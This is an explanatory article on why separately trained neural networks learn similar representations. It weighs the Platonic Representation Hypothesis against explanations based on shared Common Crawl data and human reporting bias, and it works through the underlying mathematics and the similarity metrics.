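# Does shared web data explain why neural networks learn similar representations?

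## Representational convergence and the two explanations for it

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the program does well at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text or telling photographs apart. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) recounts that since the mid-2010s, researchers have compared networks that learned separately and have often found that they organise their inputs in similar ways. A few studies also found that the similarity grows as networks become more capable. Researchers call this representational convergence, and they disagree about how far it goes and what causes it.

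One explanation is that the networks learn from much the same data, mainly text and images from the web. The other is that the data, whether or not it is the same, comes from a single world, whose structure the networks recover. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because large networks today mostly learn from the same web data, which also comes from the same world.

### How to compare two networks

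A neural network processes an input in successive layers. A representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that encodes the input at one of those layers. The length of these vectors differs between networks. For example, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) used an image model with vectors of 768 numbers and a language model with vectors of 3,200.

Suppose two language models each represent a word with only two numbers, and both receive the words "dog", "cat" and "jellyfish". The values in this example are invented.

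| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| cat | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) |
| jellyfish | (0, 5) | (−5, 0) |

A common way to compare two vectors is the inner product, which multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. For model A's "dog" and model B's "dog" this gives 4 × (−1) + 1 × 4 = 0, which means the two vectors are at right angles. The other two words also give 0, so by this measure the models appear to have nothing in common.

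Comparing the words within each model gives the same scores in both: 18 for dog and cat, 10 for cat and jellyfish, and 5 for dog and jellyfish. Model B has the same arrangement as model A, turned by ninety degrees. Ordinary training doesn't fix which way the axes point, so directly comparing vectors from two networks mostly measures an arbitrary difference in orientation. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, liken this to two maps of one city that follow different conventions for north. A landmark has different coordinates on each map, but both maps can still be good.

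A network's kernel is the table of similarities it assigns to every pair of inputs in a test set. Comparing kernels avoids the problem of the axes, and it also works when the networks' vectors have different lengths. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described the method to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Real kernels never match as neatly as the invented ones above. If "wolf" were added to the list, one model might place "dog" nearer to "wolf" while another placed it nearer to "cat".

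Much of the debate depends on one score, the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, researchers list the k other inputs closest to it in each network, calculate the fraction that the two lists share, and average this fraction over all inputs. If the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are cat, wolf and fox in one network, and wolf, fox and horse in the other, the overlap for "dog" is two thirds.

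### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training objectives, data and even modalities (kinds of data, such as text or images) are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The paper uses this phrase to mean a representation of the probabilities of the events that give rise to the data, or roughly, which things tend to occur together. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Here the networks are the prisoners, and photographs and sentences are the shadows of the real world.

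The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that capable networks learn increasingly similar representations, a possibility that Bansal and co-authors named the "Anna Karenina scenario" in 2021, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. The second is that the representation they converge on reflects the world behind the data. Similarity scores directly test only the first claim. For the second, Huh and colleagues rely on an argument about what training rewards, which they work out mathematically for an idealised world. The conference proceedings list their paper as *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which marks it as an argument for a view.

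Its first main experiment compared 78 vision models. Huh and colleagues ran each model on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved. They then gave every model 1,000 pictures from Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, and measured how much each picture's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between models in the same group. Representations were similar among models that solved many tasks and varied much more among models that solved few.

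Of the 78 models, 17 were vision transformers, the design behind most current large image models, in sizes from "tiny" to "giant". Another 60 were ResNets, an older design, most of them trained on one of several dozen image collections, many of which were synthetic. The last was an untrained ResNet. The strong group therefore probably had a larger share of models trained on large collections of photographs, and the weak group a larger share trained on synthetic images. If so, the strong models shared more training data, and their training images also showed more of the same world, so the result fits either explanation.

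In the second experiment, Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), and again compared the ten nearest neighbours. Since nobody knows in advance which layers should match, they scored the possible pairings and kept the highest score. They measured language ability by how well a model predicts web text. The better a language model predicted it, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures, and the relation was nearly linear. Alignment was highest for CLIP, a family of image models that learn from pictures together with their captions, and it fell when CLIP models were trained further on image classification.

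The best score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. This means that, on average, fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. Koepke and colleagues calculate that chance would produce a score of about 0.01, so the overlap is real. Huh and colleagues ask whether the remaining gap up to 1 is noise or major differences that still need explaining, and leave the question open.

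Later papers disagree widely about this evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the case for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) challenges how the similarity was measured.

### Common Crawl and the shared-data explanation

Common Crawl is a small American nonprofit that maintains an archive of web pages, also called Common Crawl. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 to give researchers the kind of web data that only large search companies then had. Its software follows links from page to page and saves copies of what it finds. The archive goes back to 2008, holds more than ten petabytes, grows by roughly one crawl a month, and is free for anyone to download. The October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. OpenAI reported in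 2020 that most of the training text for GPT-3, the model from which the first ChatGPT descended, came from filtered Common Crawl data. According to Common Crawl, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, examined 47 large language models released from 2019 to 2023, and at least 64% of them had learned from filtered copies of the archive. Builders of image-text datasets also use the archive, collecting the pictures its pages link to and the text attached to them.

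The shared-data explanation starts from this overlap in training data. If two language models have learned from many of the same pages, one would be expected to place "dog" and "cat" much where the other does, even if neither has recovered anything about animals beyond what the pages contain. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, argues for a version of this view. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics, and sees no evidence in it of a common model of reality. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) more cautiously concludes that, in most of the models, common statistics in the training data fit the results better than a "platonic" abstraction does, though its data cannot decide between the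 two.

Both papers bring in architecture, the design of the network itself, as a further cause. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, untrained networks with random settings were more alike than trained ones, which suggests that part of the measured similarity comes from the design rather than from any data. Shang and colleagues rotated one network's space to fit the other's, then compared the directions from one input to another, and found almost no similarity between untrained networks. The apparent effect of architecture may therefore depend on how similarity is measured. Either way, a fair test of the two explanations has to subtract architecture's effect.

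Two models trained on Common Crawl can also have fewer pages in common than that description suggests, because developers draw on different crawls and filter them differently before training. Google, for instance, built its C4 corpus from a single crawl. Baack stresses that the archive itself is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. It favours domains that many other sites link to, it leans heavily towards English, and a growing number of sites, including Facebook, block it from most or all of their pages.

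### What two models may have in common

The word "shared" covers at least four different things here.

Two models may have learned from the same documents. If an encyclopedia article about jellyfish appears word for word in both training sets, both models learn from its phrasing, mistakes and choice of examples.

Two models may have learned from the same web without having a page in common. If someone split a Common Crawl release at random into two halves, removed every page that had a copy in the other half, and trained one model on each, the documents would differ. But both halves would have the same surplus of English, the same bias towards popular sites, and about the same ratio of dog pages to jellyfish pages. Models could become alike by learning these proportions, which describe the web and only loosely reflect facts about animals.

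People with similar habits may have produced both datasets, even if neither contains web pages. For example, people decided what was worth recording in both a shelf of printed novels and a box of holiday photographs. Dogs appear far more often than jellyfish in either collection because people live with dogs, and photographers tend to hold the camera at eye height with the subject near the middle.

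The data may also come from the same world. Dogs and cats have fur and four legs, and jellyfish have neither. That difference would show up even in recordings from a camera that nobody had pointed at anything in particular.

Two models trained on the same documents also share the web, the people and the world behind those documents, but models can share a world without sharing any of the others. A high similarity score between two ordinary web-trained models therefore does little to show which of these shared factors made them similar.

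The strict form of the shared-data explanation attributes the similarity between networks to shared documents, and the looser form attributes it to shared samples of the web. The shared-world explanation attributes it to the world alone, which implies that a good part of the similarity should remain when neither the documents nor the web are the same. Neither explanation, as usually stated, accounts well for the role of human authors and photographers. If human interests make networks alike, then the networks are converging on the world as people describe and photograph it, which is wider than a set of web pages but narrower than reality. Huh and colleagues raise a related worry about the people who build the models. Researchers often aim for systems that mimic human reasoning, and this could push representations towards human-like ones even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

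How much this middle case weakens the hypothesis depends on how one reads the hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, on which models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. Human habits of writing and taking pictures are part of what generates web data, so on this reading convergence on those habits would support the hypothesis, as would some of what a sceptic attributes to the shared web. However, "reality" would then mean much less than it does in Plato's story.

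### Why different data make better evidence

Quanta Magazine describes the reasoning behind most attempts to decide between the two explanations. If several models learn from the same dataset and the stronger ones are more alike, they may represent the world more accurately, or they may only be better at picking up the quirks of that dataset. Growing similarity therefore proves little by itself. If models that learned from different datasets also grow alike, quirks are a less likely cause, and agreement between models that learned from different types of data, such as text and pictures, would be even stronger evidence against quirks.

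The reasoning is sound, but "different" must be defined as carefully as "shared". Shang and colleagues, who defend the hypothesis, acknowledge that training data cannot be completely independent at the scale of current models, since most of the language models they tested draw on overlapping data from Common Crawl, GitHub (a site for sharing program code), books and Wikipedia. They argue that overlap cannot explain everything they found, because text models and image models have little training data directly in common, and because they also found similarity between a vision model trained on the image collection ImageNet and one trained on image-text pairs from the web. Both comparisons weaken the case for shared documents as the explanation. They are weaker evidence against a shared web, since ImageNet's photographs also come from the web, and almost no evidence against shared photographers.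 Shang and colleagues say that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open question.

### Isola and Efros

Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, senior author on the 2024 paper, gave the shared-world explanation to Quanta Magazine, saying that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". He does not consider the question settled and does not expect any one paper to settle it. His position rests partly on the view that science looks for universals. On that view, cases where models do converge matter more than cases where they may not, and a common pattern explains more than a list of differences.

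Isola's side also does not claim that every network must end up the same. Huh and colleagues grant that words may never convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech. When two inputs carry different information, they expect the shared information to limit how far alignment can rise. An imperfect match between text and images therefore does not by itself refute the hypothesis. This limit also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a low score could mean either that the models differ or that a caption left something out.

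Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design, whereas most of what people encounter in the world is hard to translate. He pointed out that people still visit art museums when they could simply read the catalogue. He thinks the differences between models are more productive to study.

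Koepke, Efros and colleagues tested this objection. They conclude that text models and image models agree on broad categories but arrange the finer detail within those categories differently. They suggest overlapping *Umwelten* instead of one Platonic reality, using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the separate perceptual worlds of animals, such as a tick's world of heat gradients or a bat's world of echoes. More detailed captions narrowed the gap between text and images but did not close it, which counts against the reply that the gap exists only because the captions left things out.

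Efros and Isola thus disagree mainly about how much convergence there is. Koepke and colleagues mention shared data almost in passing, describing the agreement on broad categories as "expected from overlapping internet data". Isola could answer that a shared world would lead us to expect the same agreement. The paper's experiments vary the test pictures, the captions and the choice of trained models, but do not change the data those models were trained on, so they cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

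## What training should make models agree on

The mathematical argument behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns an idealised world. Huh and colleagues offer its result as one candidate for what networks converge on, and accept that other assumptions would give others. The argument helps separate the two explanations because only one of its steps refers to the world, and the rest concern only the data.

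### From events to a kernel

The idealised world is a sequence of separate events, each drawn with some probability. A network receives only observations of these events, such as pictures or words. Huh and colleagues assume that observation is one-to-one, meaning that an event always produces the same observation and two different events never produce the same one.

The co-occurrence probability P(a, b) measures how often observations a and b happen close together in time. It is the share of pairs consisting of a and b among all pairs of moments that fall within a chosen time window. P(a) is the share of all observations that are a.

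The network in the argument is a contrastive learner, which learns to tell positive pairs of observations from negative ones. The two observations in a positive pair come from the same window, while those in a negative pair are drawn independently. The network assigns a vector to each observation. The inner product of two vectors is its estimate of the log odds that the pair is positive, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative".

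The best possible estimate follows from counting. Among positive pairs, a and b turn up together with probability P(a, b). Among negative pairs they do so with probability P(a) × P(b). If training uses equally many of each, the odds that the pair is positive are the ratio of these two numbers, and the logarithm of that ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

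PMI is zero if a and b occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. Unequal numbers of positive and negative pairs shift every estimate by the same constant, so a contrastive learner that performs its task perfectly has a kernel equal to PMI plus a constant.

The argument has a technical gap, because not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist under a smoothness condition, but it covers only worlds where no two different events occur together more often than chance and where each event recurs near itself often enough. They expect a looser condition would be enough.

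So far the derivation has used only observations, and the learner has recovered the PMI of its data. The one-to-one assumption connects that PMI to the world. If each event has exactly one observation of its own, two observations co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them. The PMI of two pictures then equals the PMI of the two events, which equals the PMI of the two matching words. A vision model and a language model with no training data in common would therefore learn the same kernel, which would describe how events in the world co-occur.

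Without the assumption that observation is one-to-one, the earlier steps still hold, so two learners whose data have the same co-occurrence statistics end up with the same kernel, but that kernel may not match the events. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only under this assumption. Captions violate it because they leave out most of what a picture contains.

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) finds a different weakness in a proof about another type of network, which learns by predicting the representation of one view of an input from that of another. If both views show the same event, and each event produces a distinct observation, the pairs contain no information about which events occur together. Any suitably normalised function of the event then solves the task perfectly, so the representations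 learned by two networks can have nothing in common. The derivation by Huh and colleagues avoids this problem because its positive pairs can join different events. The pattern of co-occurrence makes the learners agree, so their agreement depends heavily on whether the data preserve that pattern.

### Colours

Huh and colleagues illustrated this by comparing how colours are arranged in photographs and in language. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and counted how often each pair of colours lay within four pixels of each other. They then calculated each pair's PMI and placed the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with high PMI were close. For language, they put each of 20 colour words into three plain sentences and obtained vectors from RoBERTa, a language model trained to predict missing words, and from a contrastive version of it.

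They then rotated and rescaled each layout to fit CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to equal perceived differences. All the layouts came out roughly the same. Huh and colleagues show this in pictures without a similarity score, so readers have to judge by eye how closely some twenty points match.

Colour is also a favourable case, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, so similar colours will appear side by side in almost any set of photographs. Still, the pixel counts don't depend on what people write about colour, so their match with language is at least some evidence that a model can learn from text a structure that exists outside it.

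### Yellow bananas and green ones

This example, with invented numbers, shows what can happen when observation is not one-to-one. A world contains 500 bananas, most of them yellow, and 500 apples, most of them green. Because the usual colours seem obvious, web authors write about a fruit of an unusual colour nine times as often as one of the usual colour.

| Fruit | Number in the world | PMI in the world | Mentions per fruit | Mentions in the text | PMI in the text |
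|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow banana | 450 | 0.59 | 1 | 450 | 0 |
| green banana | 50 | −1.61 | 9 | 450 | 0 |
| yellow apple | 50 | −1.61 | 9 | 450 | 0 |
| green apple | 450 | 0.59 | 1 | 450 | 0 |

In the world, 45% of the fruits are yellow bananas. Half of the fruits are bananas and half are yellow, so chance would give 25%. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "banana" and "yellow" is therefore ln(0.45/0.25) ≈ 0.59. In the text, all four combinations of fruit and color are equally common, so each makes up the 25% expected by chance, and every PMI is ln 1 = 0.

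Two models that learn perfectly from this text will agree perfectly with each other but be wrong about the world. This can happen even if they share no training pages, as long as the people who wrote those pages had the same habit of favoring unusual fruit. Larger networks and more text of the same kind would only bring the models closer to the same mistake. A vision model trained on photographs of all 1,000 fruits would learn the correct values and disagree with both of them. But if photographers also preferred unusual fruit by nine to one, the vision model would make the same mistake, so agreement between text and vision models would not prove that they were right.

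Linguists call this habit reporting bias: people tend not to state the obvious. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. They also asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects has each of eleven colours. In the books, 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour came directly after a colour word, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as cars. The language models they tested, all small by today's standards, matched the distorted colour frequencies in text better than the frequencies people reported.

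In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters and found that scale changed the result. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books gives the right answer 43.9% of the time. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were right 82.3% and 80.8% of the time when given five worked examples. As models grew, their answers moved closer to human judgements, while their agreement with the book counts levelled off or fell.

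Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may learn from longer passages that state the typical colour, or may learn what a word like "most" implies. The text in the banana example contains only pairs of fruits and colours, so no model could recover the truth from it. Real text also includes recipes and descriptions of how bananas ripen, so a large model can learn more about the world from biased writing than counts of neighbouring words suggest.

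Other omissions are harder to fix. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched the captions of LAION-2B, a very large collection of web images, and estimate that only 0.1% actually describe where things are relative to each other, 0.2% describe what comes before or after, and 1.7% give a count. Someone captioning a photograph of two pets writes "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the position mattered. On tests of these skills and of negation, openly available models scored on average 54 points below people. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap, but captions written to special instructions helped.

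Kamath and colleagues set colour aside as an easier case. Black shoes and a black horse look much the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. "Before" is harder to transfer, because scenes before a game and before an exam look nothing alike. If the researchers are right, scale removes only the biases that a model can correct by combining other evidence. Models trained on human captions would then lack the same things, and this could show up as convergence in a similarity score.

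### Many tasks, capacity and simplicity

The derivation describes a learner that has already found the best solution. Huh and colleagues give three reasons why real training should bring networks towards a common solution. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and predicting the next word of any text involves many tasks. Second, a larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to be able to reach the best solution. Third, they argue that networks are biased towards simple solutions among those that fit the data, and that this bias strengthens with network size.

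All three would make models more alike as they grow, whether the common solution described the world or only the web. Only the many-tasks argument, which researchers have since tested in artificial worlds, links that solution directly to the world. Huh and colleagues reason that a model that does better on more data also does better on reality. That holds if the data are a fair sample of reality, and in the banana example they are not. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them, and the shared-data explanation would predict the same.

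### When models have to agree

Other researchers have looked for conditions that mathematically guarantee agreement. Many networks, including language models such as GPT-2, use the same final step to calculate probabilities. The network turns an input x, such as the beginning of a sentence, into a vector f(x), and it has a vector g(y) for each possible answer y, such as each word that might come next. It then gives y a probability proportional to the exponential of the inner product of f(x) and g(y).

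Roeder and co-authors proved in 2021 that if two such networks give every answer the same probability for every input, one invertible linear map turns all the f(x) vectors of one network into those of the other. This property is called linear identifiability. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem and gives its conditions, which are that the two networks' vectors have the same number of dimensions and vary in every direction of the space.

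The proof uses the logarithm of one answer's probability relative to that of a fixed reference answer, which equals the inner product of f(x) with a known vector. Each answer therefore gives a linear equation for f(x), and enough different answers determine it. GPT-2 has enough, because its roughly 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) far outnumber the entries in its vectors. Since both networks produce the same logarithms, their vectors differ only by a linear change of coordinates.

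Two networks can satisfy the theorem and still have different kernels, because a linear map can stretch space as well as rotate it, and stretching can change which inputs are nearest neighbours. The theorem's premise also concerns only predictions about data, so two language models that had learned the distorted banana text equally well would satisfy it.

Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee similar representations. They measure the difference between two networks' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that gives the most weight to probable outcomes. However small this divergence must be, they can construct two networks that satisfy the limit but whose vectors no linear map can match. Both networks are almost certain of the same answers, but answers that lie next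 to each other in one network's space lie far apart in the other's. For example, if an image classifier is 99.99% sure of "dog", changing its second guess from "cat" to "truck" barely affects the divergence, yet its representation may be quite different.

In practice, they also found that some networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified about equally well but had clearly dissimilar representations. In separate tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. This fits the capacity argument, but it means the similarity comes from how large networks learn, since good predictions alone do not guarantee it.

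To agree exactly on PMI, learners need the right kind of training objective as well as the right data. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed a small mathematical model of two contrastive learners with different objectives. With enough data, the learners agree on the order of all distances, for example that "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "jellyfish", but not on how much closer. They also report that several predictions failed for trained networks that did not meet the assumptions of their theorems.

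In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove the strongest result, for a very simple kind of network called a deep linear network. It multiplies its input by one matrix after another, without the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks use. They place it between fixed matrices that represent the rest of a larger network. They show that two such networks, even with different widths and depths, end up with representations that match perfectly up to rotation and scale at every pair of layers.

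This is surprising because almost none of the equally good solutions match. Multiplying a layer by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the next layer alters the representation but not the output. The matching solutions result from the training method, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network from small random samples of the data. Its finite, noisy steps lead it towards solutions where the gradients are small, and in this model those are exactly the solutions that match. The match doesn't depend on having many tasks or greater capacity.

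The theorem allows the two networks' training data to differ only in how the inputs are encoded. Each network receives the same inputs, re-encoded by its own invertible matrix, and the same labels. An invertible matrix loses no information, so this is the one-to-one assumption again. Ziyin and Chuang show that if each network's inputs also contain features that the other's lack, the match generally fails unless the labels depend only on the shared features. The match also fails if the labels are re-encoded differently for each network, though Ziyin and Chuang say nobody has yet confirmed this prediction in experiments.

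Weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small, also breaks the perfect match. Huh and colleagues had named it as a possible source of the simplicity that drives convergence, so the two accounts differ on its effect.

Ziyin and Chuang's theorem about linear networks shows that perfect convergence is possible and that the training method alone can select it, but language models may converge for a different reason. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares such solvable cases to the harmonic oscillator in physics, which builds intuition for messier systems.

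Agreement also means something different in each of these results. Ziyin and Chuang's networks agree up to rotation and scale, Roeder's up to any invertible linear map, and Shi's only on the order of distances. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis true or false until its defenders specify which of these differences between representations count.

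### The circle of months

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to tracing a shared structure to its source. Many kinds of language models arrange the months in a circle. Karkada and colleagues explain this with word embedding models, which are simple models that learn one vector per word only from how often words occur near each other. These models capture the strongest patterns in a table of approximate PMI values for every pair of words.

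In English text, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March, for example, occur together about as often as June and August. This makes each row of the months' PMI table a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. The main patterns in any table of this form are sine and cosine waves. Using the slowest pair as coordinates places the months on a circle. Historical years follow the same rule, but the last year doesn't lead back to the first, so they form an open curve. These predictions matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

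They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from a table of how often 25,000 words occur together in Wikipedia, and computed the vectors again. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May, which has other meanings). Information about the order remained in the months' co-occurrences with words such as "ski", which occurs more with December than with August, and "beach", which occurs more with August. When they replaced these seasonal words with number words, the circle did not appear.

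This result counts against the strict form of the shared-data explanation. Any two collections of text with the same symmetry should produce the same circle, even if they have no documents in common. The time of year, which causes the symmetry, also exists outside text, but a model learns about it from people writing in particular places. Text from Australia would presumably give the same circle of months, with "ski" on the opposite side.

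*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that convergence has a limit. If relations between concepts shape representations, models should converge in how they represent related concepts, even distant ones, but need not place unrelated concepts the same way. Two models could then arrange the months the same way but place them differently relative to bananas.

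### Reality or human practice

Philosophers and some machine-learning researchers object that even a perfect proof of convergence would not support the Platonic conclusion. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the measurements and the use of kernels. But a kernel contains only relations between inputs, and the contrastive learner recovers a co-occurrence statistic of the process that generates the data. The mathematics does not require an ideal object behind these relations.

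The paper proposes a reading based on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the things we call "games" share no single feature but are connected by overlapping resemblances. On this reading, pictures and words go together because people use them together, within limits set by the physical world. The geometry on which models converge would then reflect how people used them at a particular time, and that use changes.

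Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, also accept that representations align but reject the Platonic interpretation. They point out that all the available data come from humans on Earth. The common structure might reflect how human brains process information, the environments people live in, or the methods that produce the vectors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that the hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about. A vector that responds to "banana" might stand for the fruit or only for the way people write about it, and a high similarity score is compatible with both.

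Huh and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They allow that an "event" may be only a label that connects observations, with no further physical meaning. In a footnote, they cite scholars who think Plato's allegory rejects the idea of a true world state. They suggest there that the joint distribution of these labels could be the Platonic reality. If so, the hypothesis was about relations from the start, and the objection applies to little more than its name.

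The best reply to the rest of the objection is that relations can be accurate or inaccurate. A road map shows only relations between places, but it is still wrong if it puts Lyon north of Paris. In the banana example, the text and the world each give a table of co-occurrences, and only one table is correct. The months experiment supports this reply up to a point. Karkada and colleagues removed the cases where months are mentioned together, and the months still formed a circle because the seasons affect so many other words. But people wrote those words too, so the experiment removed only one habit of human writing.

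The objection therefore succeeds against the metaphysics, which the hypothesis hardly needs, but it doesn't settle whether the relations come mainly from the world or from the people who describe it. The two explanations predict nearly the same results as long as people write the texts and take the pictures. Researchers could distinguish them by using data that nobody selected or by studying changes in practice over time. If practice matters most, models trained on writing from different centuries should differ even about things that have not changed physically.

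### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results when two models' training data differ in a particular way. In the table below, "similarity" means the similarity that remains after subtracting the effect of the networks' design.

| What differs between the two models' data | If shared documents cause the similarity | If shared samples of the web cause it | If a shared world causes it |
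|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: two halves of one web crawl with no page in common | Most of the similarity disappears | It stays | It stays |
| Source: web pages for one model, text that was never on the web for the other | Most of it disappears | Much of it disappears | Much of it stays, where both sources record the same facts |
| Modality: web text for one model, unrelated web photographs for the other | Most of it disappears | Some stays, because both contain the web's mix of topics | It stays, up to the limit of what text and photographs both record |
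| World: two artificial worlds with different facts, described according to the same habits | It disappears, as it would with any other change of documents | Some stays, because the habits of description are the same | It disappears where the facts differ and stays where they are the same |

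## Measuring how alike two representations are

All of these predictions are about whether similarity stays or disappears, so testing them requires a similarity score. The score must depend on what the networks have learned and not on other properties such as their size. Researchers in this debate mostly use mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks.

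### What the scores compare

Write N_A(i) for the k inputs closest to input i in network A, and N_B(i) for those in network B. For a test set of n inputs, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is

overlap = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where the bars count the inputs that both sets contain. The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, how they rank among themselves, or where either network puts the remaining inputs.

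CKA compares two entire kernels. Researchers first subtract a network's average vector from all its vectors, then take inner products to get a centred kernel, K_A or K_B. In its usual linear form,

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √[ Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)² ]

with each sum running over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other, so rotating a network's space or enlarging it evenly makes no difference. Large entries dominate the sums. A few directions in which the inputs vary most can therefore decide the score, and disagreement about finer detail barely lowers it.

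RSA, which comes from neuroscience, lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. Koepke and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. With N pairs and no ties,

RSA = 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (N(N² − 1))

where δ is the difference between a pair's rank in one list and its rank in the other. In this form only the order of the distances matters. Every pair counts equally, so close neighbours carry little weight: 1,024 inputs form 523,776 pairs, and at most 10,240 of those join an input to one of its ten nearest neighbours.

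A small example shows how the scores can conflict. Model A is from the first example with dogs and jellyfish, and model C is a new invented model.

| Pair | Distance in model A | Distance in model C |
|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| cat and jellyfish | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| dog and jellyfish | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The three distances have the same order in models A and C, so RSA is 1. Each word also has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap with k = 1 is 1. CKA is lower, at 0.94, because dog and cat are much closer together in model A than in model C, relative to their distance from jellyfish.

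CKA often gives real networks a higher score than RSA does. Koepke and colleagues compared an image model with 12 language models, using ImageNet pictures and long captions written by another model. They took the agreement between two good image models as a ceiling. Agreement between pictures and text reached 83–92% of that ceiling in CKA, but only 51–58% in RSA. The three strongest directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. When Koepke and colleagues kept only those three, RSA between pictures and text was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the weaker directions back. The weaker directions were similar across models of the same modality, so they were not noise.

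### How far 0.16 is from chance

Huh and colleagues' best score was 0.16, on a test set of 1,024 picture-caption pairs with k = 10. If the two models had nothing in common, each of a picture's ten neighbours would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being among the caption's ten neighbours, so the expected score would be about 0.01.

The models therefore share 1.6 neighbours in ten, about sixteen times as many as expected by chance. Much of the later argument is about whether that overlap matters more than the 8.4 in ten they don't share.

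### Width and the search for the best layer

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores can rise with network size even if the networks share nothing. Huh and colleagues had compared language models of increasing size, so this bias could produce a false trend in their results.

One cause is width, the length of a network's vectors. CKA can also be written as a sum of squared covariances, one for each pair of a coordinate in network A and a coordinate in network B. In a finite test set, two unrelated coordinates almost never have a covariance of exactly zero. Squares are never negative, so these small accidental values add up instead of cancelling. For independent vectors with d_A and d_B standardised coordinates, the expected total is d_A × d_B / (n − 1).

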